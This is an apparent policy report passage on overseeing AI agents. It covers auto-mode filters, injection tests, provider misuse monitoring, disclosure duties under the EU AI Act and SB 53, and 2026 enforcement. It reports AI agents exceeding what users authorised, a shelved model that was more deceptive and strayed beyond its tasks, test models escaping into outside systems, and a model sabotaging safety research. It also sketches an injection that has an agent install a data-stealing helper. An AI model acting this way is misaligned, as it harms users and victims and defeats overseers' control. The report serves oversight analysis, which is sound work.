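Reviewing only consequential actions has the best evidence. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology developer, who built a filter that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. This makes the workload manageable, as long as the filter identifies the sensitive actions.

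Auto mode filters in a similar way, letting an agent read files and edit the current project freely while a separate model checks riskier actions before they happen. In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

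The results are better against hijacking. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 ways of planting hostile instructions, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with auto mode on. Much of this is due to the models themselves, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even with auto mode and permission requests both off. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83 percent of the time under OpenAI's own automated review. Willison suggests an attack that might still work, in which the instructions for a piece of software tell the agent to install a helper program that secretly steals data. Installing a helper program is an ordinary step, so a filter would be unlikely to stop it.

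Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. adamleonsmith argues in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the agent may ignore it. An agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but cannot send or delete them. The same article cites a "rule of 2" from Spain's data protection authority, under which an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous actions that affect people. These limits do not depend on anyone's attention. They are less convenient, because somebody has to configure each new ability, and Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but demanding to maintain.

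Sampling is the cheapest method and has the least direct evidence. If each action has a 5 percent chance of review, a reviewer has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one step of an attack with 50 harmful steps (1 − 0.95^50). But if reviewers recognise the harmful steps they see at the testers' rate of 13.6 percent, the chance of catching the attack falls to about 29 percent. For an attack with one decisive step, it is below 1 percent. Reviewing actions afterwards can also be too late to prevent the damage.

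All of these methods protect the person who controls the agent. A malicious user can grant the agent every permission and approve every sensitive action. Auto mode won't stop this user either, because it mainly checks whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic designed it to guard against agents that are overeager, mistaken, hijacked or pursuing goals of their own. It refuses some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside server, but users can switch it off or run the command themselves.

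### Monitoring by the provider

The company that runs the model, by contrast, can watch the user as well as the agent. Providers, not overseers appointed by deployers, noticed the spying and extortion campaigns of 2025 and the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds suspicious activity through automated detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then examine what the user was doing, try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's defences.

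A provider sees the requests that reach its model and the model's replies, including the commands an agent wants to run. It also sees their volume and timing, which helped reveal the scale of the spying campaign. It knows much less about what happens outside the model. Anthropic's researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could not reliably group requests into sessions when customers had built their own agents. One group of actions in their data involved secret routes for stealing keys, disguised as ordinary software features. The researchers believed many such actions were tests but could not be sure.

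Published accounts rarely give the time between an attacker's first request and its detection. They do give some related figures:

| Case | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | 10 days | Investigation after detection |
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Victims before the accounts closed |
| Mexican government, 2025–26 | About 2.5 months | Length of the campaign |
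| French-speaking activist, 2026 | 1 month | Campaign on stolen keys |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | About 3 weeks | Use of one stolen key |

Attacks can succeed within hours. In Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters cases, one intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another breach went from first entry to bulk theft in hours. Monitoring that takes weeks to identify an attacker may protect later victims, but not the first ones. Some delay is hard to avoid, because investigators who close an account on weak evidence may cut off an honest security tester.

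Monitoring also misses attackers who run open-weight models privately, and it is less effective against those who use stolen keys. The Mexican hacker divided the work between Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company could see the whole operation in its own records. The published cases include only attackers who were caught, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of misuse the providers detect.

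Most of the people who lose privacy when providers monitor for misuse are honest customers. People give agents medical records, unreleased software and private correspondence, and a provider can look for crime in this material only by scanning it. Anthropic limits access to user data in some of its research. Its study of agent autonomy relied on classifications by Claude, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data to check them. Its comparison of harm under auto mode and manual approval used only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. Misuse investigators, however, do review what a suspected user did. Restricting them to summaries would protect innocent suspects' privacy but make it harder to distinguish a security test from a real intrusion.

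No law described so far expressly requires a provider to monitor its customers for criminal use. The closest is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce systemic risks. A provider whose model gives hackers substantial help would struggle to show that it had reduced those risks if it did not monitor for misuse.

The Code of Practice requires some monitoring after release but does not specify the method. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code lists measures such as incident monitoring tools only as options and does not discuss emergency stops for agents. A signatory could scan every request, only some, or none if it can justify relying on other safeguards. The duty to report serious incidents gives providers little reason to monitor more closely, because it applies where a provider can establish a causal link between its model and the harm, and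 a company that keeps few records of its customers' activity can seldom do so.

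## What the documents contain and leave out

Outsiders learn what a provider found in testing and monitoring mainly through documents. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should decide what to publish based on who will read it and which decisions it might inform. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how its safeguards failed in testing, while a business deciding whether to connect an agent to its payroll needs to know which permissions are dangerous. No document the law requires gives both readers what they need.

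### The main documents and their readers

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation. The provider must describe the system's intended purpose, its versions, and the hardware and software it works with, and explain how it designed, trained and tested the system. The documentation must also set out the system's limits, the oversight measures, the risk management process under Article 9 and the plan for monitoring after release. It must cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, but Annex IV ties these to the intended purpose. Criminal misuse would therefore appear mainly in the risk management part, and only if the provider had treated it as foreseeable.

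The Model Report has to contain much more about misuse. Commitment 7 of the Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a signatory to give the AI Office the results of its risk modelling and of every relevant evaluation, and to explain how it brought out the model's abilities. The signatory must compare the risks with and without safeguards, and describe the safeguards' limitations. It must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could use these samples to see whether a model that failed a hacking test had nearly succeeded or had misunderstood the task.

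Under California's SB 53, large developers publish a framework covering their risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and response to incidents. The transparency report for each new model gives the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and summaries of risk assessments. A developer may include this report in its system card, and otherwise largely decides what goes into the card.

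| Document | Main contents | Readers | Coverage of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Purpose, design, tests, oversight, risk management | Authorities on request; an assessment body where the Act requires one | Whatever the provider identified under Article 9 |
| Model Report (Code of Practice) | Risk models, evaluations, safeguards, reasons for release | AI Office | Cyber offence and other systemic risks |
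| System card | Capabilities, tests, safeguards | Anyone | Varies by developer |
| Framework (SB 53) | Thresholds, safeguards, security, incident response | Anyone | General approach to catastrophic misuse |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Intended uses, restrictions, summaries of assessments | Anyone | Results on catastrophic misuse |

Measure 7.2 of the Code contains the requirement that could reveal the most about autonomous misuse. A signatory must justify its decision to release the model, in what engineers call a safety case, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company that relies on monitoring could write that its justification fails if a simulated attack goes unnoticed for more than a day, while one that relies on checking its customers' identities could name the large-scale theft of API keys. A provider could write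 down any of the seven enabling conditions in this way before an attack happens.

However, the measure does not require the conditions to be measurable. A company could write that its argument would fail if the model became "significantly more capable", and a regulator would struggle to tell when that had happened. The public may never see the conditions, because the published summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The AI Office should receive the conditions promptly. It may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, but the signatory must still send an interim version with the Measure 7.2 information without delay.

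### How complete the public documents are

In 2024, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and found that developers had filled in some standard sections much more often than others.

The most detailed survey of agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

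Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 (56 percent) of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. The share was 66 percent for agents that automate business processes and 44 percent for chat-based agents. Only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 13 agents showed "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent.

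A blank field means only that the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have tested the agent privately. A full set of entries doesn't mean that an agent resists misuse, either. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and the spies used it in September 2025.

Companies that develop AI models seem to have disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using reports from seven companies and information the researchers gathered about the other six. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. But some companies had stopped publishing information they once disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example,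 gave figures for its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Many of the indicators cover topics such as training data and energy, so IBM's score does not show that its models are hard to misuse. Two other findings are more relevant to misuse. Companies usually published evaluations of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They also disclosed little about how people used their models after release.

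*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, so they don't reflect whether a company breaks its promises or does more than it promised.

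Companies also revise these commitments, often without saying so clearly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frameworks and checked whether each company's account of a revision identified the important changes. The accounts omitted 30 percent of these changes. The figure rises to 64 percent if it includes changes they mentioned without explaining the substance or direction. About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and companies were more likely to leave these unexplained than changes that strengthened a commitment. A Claude-based system did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, but no second person coded them independently.

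The Code requires a changelog that describes how and why a framework has changed, and California requires a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu points out that neither requires a list of every changed commitment. Anthropic publishes a detailed list for its Frontier Compliance Framework, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the list is hard to check because Anthropic has withdrawn the text of the first three.

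Some system cards, by contrast, are too long for most readers. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards. They contain about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Comparing the models would still be hard, because companies choose different tests or run the same test with different tools and settings.

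Important findings can also be easy to miss. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's review, which compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. In British government tests included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card also reported that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking hijacking through planted instructions. The reviewers found that Anthropic had disclosed these results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with giving more information than its competitors in some areas.

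Outsiders also could not reproduce several of Anthropic's headline benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Readers may therefore be unable to check a result even when a card reports it in full.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a tool for organising and scoring evaluation reports, warns that developers might pass off a high documentation score as proof of rigorous testing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing methods of evaluating AI systems have not been shown to be usable or effective in practice. None of the studies described here measured whether better documentation reduces misuse.

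### Late and missing system cards

Some cards appear only after people have started using the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It said the card came later because the release was experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. According to Campsie and colleagues, xAI published no extensive documentation for any Grok model before Grok 4.6.

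Google's explanation is weak on misuse, because attackers can use an experimental model as soon as it is available. OpenAI's explanation is stronger, because a model no more capable than its predecessors gives attackers little new help unless its safeguards are weaker.

The Code is partly in line with OpenAI's reasoning, since it waives the public summary for "similarly safe or safer" models, but the AI Office must still receive the Model Report itself. California requires a transparency report by the time a model is released. The state's legislators gave as one reason for acting their finding that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The finding appears in a passage of SB 53 reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases.

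### From the model provider to the deployer

A danger that arises from combining several companies' products may appear in none of their documents, even if each company documents its own product well. Suppose a developer sells access to a model, a software company uses it to build an office agent, and a wholesaler uses that agent to process orders. The developer has tested the model's hacking skills but does not know that the software company has connected it to email and file storage. The software company knows about those connections but has not seen the full results of the hacking tests. The wholesaler knows that it gave the agent an administrator's password and lets it run overnight without anyone approving its actions, but it cannot inspect the model.

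A criminal who steals an employee's login to the agent benefits from all three decisions. The criminal then controls a capable model with access to the company's systems, at a time when nobody is watching.

The law does little to bring these facts together. The Code requires a signatory to document how its model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to help companies that build on its model understand the model's capabilities and limits, but the detailed record of evaluations and adversarial tests is for the AI Office. If the agent is not high-risk, the software company does not have to write Annex IV documentation or give the wholesaler the instructions that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

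Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between these companies. They call the result a "many-hands problem" and conclude that duties that rely on disclosure by providers do not adequately address it. Staufer and colleagues found an example in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to create their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested Breeze's security, but did not give the methods or results.

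Of the seven enabling conditions, tool access is the most likely to go undocumented, because responsibility for it is split among companies. The developer can list the tools used in its tests, but the builder chooses others and the deployer decides which files and passwords the tools can reach. Staufer and colleagues therefore warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

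Information about harmful users also gets lost. The developer knows its direct customer, the software company, but may not know who is instructing the agent. The wholesaler knows its employees but may not realise that somebody else is using an employee's account.

Late detection depends on records that may be scattered or missing. The developer sees requests to the model, the builder may record what the agent did, and the deployer could notice its effects. Staufer and colleagues found no monitoring of use for 12 of the 30 agents in the index, other than, at most, a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Potential victims also have trouble recognising agents. Six products imitated an ordinary Chrome browser when they visited websites, and only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check.

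The documents cover safeguards only in part, because the developer can describe the protections in its model but not the ones that a builder adds or a customer switches off. They give a fuller account of what the model can do and how cheaply it can run at scale, since both depend largely on the developer. They mostly leave out exposed targets, because nobody in the supply chain knows the weaknesses of a stranger the agent might attack.

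An outside assessor could bring some of the facts together. Kim and colleagues designed a procedure in which the assessor identifies and interviews the people responsible for each stage of a system's life, from the designers to the users. They tried the procedure on a tool for labelling business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were encouraging, but neither trial involved a general agent or a deliberate attacker.

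### Details that help both checkers and attackers

Fuller documents can also make an attack easier. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with hacking. An outsider checking this figure would want to see the exact requests, including the 2 percent that worked, but an attacker could copy the ones that worked. Publishing evidence from real attacks raises the same problem. If Anthropic had published the network addresses missing from its 2025 account, the spies would also have learned which of their servers investigators had found.

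Much of what readers need is less sensitive. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things a report on an AI evaluation should cover: the evaluators' identity, the scope of their work, their methods, the resources and access they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed it. If outside testers had three weeks and a version of the model without filters, readers need to know that to judge whether a failed attack is meaningful evidence, and an attacker gains little from learning it. The methods are harder to publish safely, because they may include successful prompts or software that directs an attack.

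Companies may also want to keep information from competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures about models that companies use internally. It acknowledges that openness about AI research could intensify the race between developers, but considers this risk small compared with the benefit of better outside oversight.

Confidential filing allows the most detail of the three ways the laws handle sensitive information. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and can ask for more samples from the tests. But independent researchers don't see the report and can't look for mistakes in it, so the quality of the check depends on the AI Office alone.

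Redaction lets more people read the document. SB 53 allows developers to remove material from their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A reader who sees that a company removed the results of a cyber test can at least ask a regulator about them.

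The Code lets signatories omit details from a summary that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and does not expressly require them to mark the omissions. If a summary does not mention stolen API keys, the reader cannot tell whether the company found no problem, never looked, or left the finding out.

Secrecy about a safeguard can also mislead honest users. Simula reports that Anthropic added a background measure that lowers its model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Secrecy may make such a measure harder for an attacker to notice and get round. But a customer could mistake a weakened answer for the model's best, and an outside tester could underestimate what the model can do.

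Outsiders could verify some facts without seeing the sensitive material. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that nobody outside a company can currently confirm that it released the same system it tested, or that the test records are complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where each component has a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If the file changes, so does the hash. An inspector could detect a substitution by comparing the hashes of the tested model and the model in use, without the model being published, but matching hashes would not show whether the testers had tried hard enough.

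## Who reads the documents, and what follows

Under the Code of Practice, the people who decide whether to change a product or hold it back in response to a risk assessment nearly always work for the company that wrote the assessment. Regulators can intervene, but they usually see the documents around the time of release, and they have far fewer staff than the companies they supervise.

### From a finding to a release decision

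Commitment 4 of the Code, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes the decision to proceed with a model depend on the risk assessment. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory explains in its Framework how it will use its risk tiers to judge each systemic risk and the overall risk, and why a model that meets these criteria is safe enough. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release, so a company that finds an unacceptable risk during training should not keep training and leave the question until launch.

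Suppose a company has decided to act once a model can take over a simulated network in 30 percent of its attempts, and a new model succeeds in 35 percent. The company cannot release the model as it stands, so it adds a filter that blocks most attack requests and offers the unfiltered model only to security firms it has checked. A second assessment finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the company releases the model. This could comply with the Code, but the company itself chose the 30 percent threshold, designed the filter and judged it good enough.

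Other findings may have no threshold to cross, because the Code requires tiers only for model capability, one of the seven enabling conditions. If an exercise showed that a company took three weeks to notice a stolen API key, the model would stay in the same tier because its capabilities had not changed. The company would still have to consider the finding, because its safety margin must allow for people getting round safeguards. But the effect would depend on somebody's judgement, whereas the 35 percent score triggers a defined procedure.

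The Code also suggests how a company should divide responsibility for these decisions. A board committee would oversee the process, and senior managers in areas such as research and product would be responsible for the risks. Another executive, who doesn't run those areas, would monitor their work, and an internal auditor would report to the board. The separation is useful because a head of product has reasons to want a launch, but the Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto.

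Outsiders have no say in a company's release decisions unless the company gives them one. A signatory must state in its Framework whether input from others, including governments, influences its decisions, and in its Model Report whether such input influenced the decision about that model. It can answer no to both. The AI Office does not approve releases either, and it may receive the full report only after the release.

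| Who | Power over a release | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Withhold, restrict or change the model | Before release |
| Independent evaluators under the Code | Test the model and publish findings, normally after a delay of no more than 30 business days | Before and after release |
| The Commission, through the AI Office | Demand information, access, safeguards, restriction or recall, and impose fines | After release |
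| California's attorney general | Sue for a civil penalty under SB 53 | After a breach |

This arrangement can be defended on practical grounds, because the developer knows its model best and an office that had to approve every release would either delay harmless products or approve dangerous ones without examining them properly. Its weakness is that the company gets the revenue from a launch, while other people bear most of the harm if criminals misuse the model.

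### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes decide against a launch. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, and in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

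The company therefore enforced an internal gate even though doing so delayed a product. The public accounts omit the model's scores, the standard it missed, how far below that standard it fell, who made the final decision, and whether anyone could have overruled Jain, so readers cannot judge how reliable the gate is. Disclosure laws do little to bring out these details, because California's transparency report and the Code's Model Report are both tied to a model's release, and a company that shelves a model may never have to write either.

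The case is also only indirect evidence about misuse. OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix a model that ignores the limits of its task, because such a model worries honest customers. That reason is weaker when a model obediently helps criminals, since it may still please its other users. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the law contributed, because the decision came five weeks after the AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers, but also after a summer in which OpenAI had been in the news for a serious safety failure.

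Before that failure, a warning had not been enough to stop the work. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, cites an investigation by safety experts. They found that OpenAI staff had noticed abnormal communications by models during tests in May but let training continue, so the problem became part of the trained model. The staff had the relevant information in May, as their colleagues did in September, but in May nobody treated it as a reason to stop.

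### Staff and access at the AI Office

The AI Office is the outside body best placed to notice when a company misjudges a risk, because it receives the unredacted Model Report. Published counts of its staff differ, partly because they cover different teams. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports an earlier reply to a member of the European Parliament from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds.

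The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is hiring, but on a smaller scale. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 staff between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027.

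Whether 36 people are enough depends on what they have to do. Suppose ten companies each file four new or updated Model Reports a year. Forty reports would be manageable if officials only had to read them and ask questions. But suppose the Office also wanted to repeat the main tests, with four officials spending four weeks on each of the four risks that every signatory must assess:

40 reports × 4 risks × 4 officials × 4 weeks = 2,560 weeks of work

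If each official works 44 weeks a year and does nothing else, 36 officials can supply 1,584 weeks and a unit of 100 could supply 4,400. On these assumptions, the present unit could check selected results but would have to take most on trust. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell make the same complaint about the law in general. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

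Politis reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's supervision and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has become its chief scientific adviser. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had earlier reported that the adviser post was still vacant after the application deadline had passed, as was the post of head of the safety unit. The Code's chairs blamed the EU's recruitment rules for the hiring difficulties. They pointed to the British AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from leading AI companies by approaching them directly and paying much more than government usually does.

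Officials also need access to the model, because a written report can't show how the model responds to attacks the company didn't try. Until August 2026, they relied on companies to offer access voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. The Commission can now insist on access where it needs it.

The chairs also identified a gap that particularly affects misuse. Staff at the Office were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what they meant for enforcement. The chairs proposed a separate unit to do this. When ARTEX appeared in July 2026, such a unit could have asked every signatory whether its earlier cyber tests were still valid.

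Some warnings may now come from people who know the products well. According to Politis, the Office has opened separate reporting channels for the public, whistleblowers at AI companies, and businesses that build on other companies' models. These businesses could provide information about tools and permissions that the model's developer never sees.

### The first enforcement test

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally gained access to outside organisations' systems. These were failures of control rather than misuse, because no malicious customer was involved. They still became the first real test of the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Commission would use the same powers against a company that had neglected the risk of criminal use.

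The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

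OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Uuk's newsletter describes further questions from the Commission, reported in November, about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

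Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore spent more than three months collecting facts under its new powers. That pace is reasonable for a legal case that a large company will contest, but slow compared with the attacks of 2026, in which criminals moved from a first intrusion to bulk theft within hours.

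The incidents also tested the duty to report. The Code gives a signatory five days to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The explanation of the root cause can wait for a later report. OpenAI told the AI Office about its July incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its models had also left their test environment. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged this failure and that the Act required a report. The duty already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

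A company might also satisfy the regulator without solving the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, notes that a provider can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut down one model and is using another. He wants regulators to specify which safeguards they may demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the danger. Such an order would be easier to check than a promise to improve risk assessment.

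### Does the research exemption cover testing before release?

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply to these tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu adds that a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company testing an unreleased model has no duties for that model yet, even if the test is dangerous.

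The structure of the Act supports this view. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market or into service. He also said experts have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release. A company could add that the law is meant to encourage it to look for dangerous capabilities, and that it will look less hard if each experiment could lead to a fine.

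The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, until the model's retirement. Before the incidents, Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules, had already described the Commission as dating the lifecycle from that point. The Code uses similar language, and its Measure 4.2 expressly restricts further development when a risk is unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which makes it awkward for them to argue that development is outside the regulator's authority. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, so a court would still have to interpret the Act itself.

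*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) helps separate two questions that public debate often merges. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, wrote the paper before the incidents.

The duties of Article 55 apply to a model that a company intends to sell, and the Code says work on them should begin during development. Even if the exemption protects individual experiments, the company must have an adequate assessment by the time of release, and the Commission can then ask how it was made.

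The other concerns a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo considers this an open question, but argues that the Act applies once a company uses an AI system for its own purposes, unless it developed and uses the system solely for scientific research. Testing before that internal use would probably remain exempt. The argument depends partly on the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". A model used only in a California laboratory fits that wording less well, although Pistillo also considers other ways the Act could apply, such as when a system's output is used in the EU.

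Law firms have given companies more reassuring advice. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says the Act generally does not apply to a model used purely internally, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. The second condition could matter if an escaped model reads personal data on somebody else's server, because the Commission can argue that the model's use has affected people's rights, even though the company did not intend this.

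The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, held outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. These companies had meant to keep their models inside a test environment, so the definition fits poorly even when a model enters a real company's network.

The models involved may not all have the same legal status. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of two involved in the July incident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model used only internally. The Commission would have an easier case over a model on sale in Europe than over one OpenAI never meant to sell, but the internal model seems to have done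 more of the damage. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope.

People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. This is the Commission's most promising approach, because it concerns what the company should have foreseen and does not require every experiment to comply with the Act. It can still succeed only if the company had a duty to assess the risk at that stage.

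This question matters less for autonomous misuse, because criminals mostly use models that are already on sale, and the Act clearly applies to those. The exemption would matter if someone stole an unreleased model or an employee misused one. California's SB 53 avoids much of the uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

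### Disputes over Grok and SB 53

Two other disputes from 2026 concern duties a company had to meet before release or while it kept a published promise. Both involve laws that already applied, and each is about a particular document.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal proceeding against the social network X over Grok, the AI model built into it, after users had made sexualised images of real people. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission said it would examine whether X had carried out such an assessment before adding Grok's functions in the EU and had sent the Commission the report.

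This duty is relatively easy to enforce. The Commission only has to prove that X had no report on the relevant date, not how a better assessment would have read. But a company can meet the duty with a poor report. If X had a report that barely mentioned abusive images, the Commission would have to argue about what a competent company should have foreseen, as it would under the AI Act. It must make that argument anyway for the other part of its case, about whether X properly reduced the risks. Opening a proceeding does not establish a breach.

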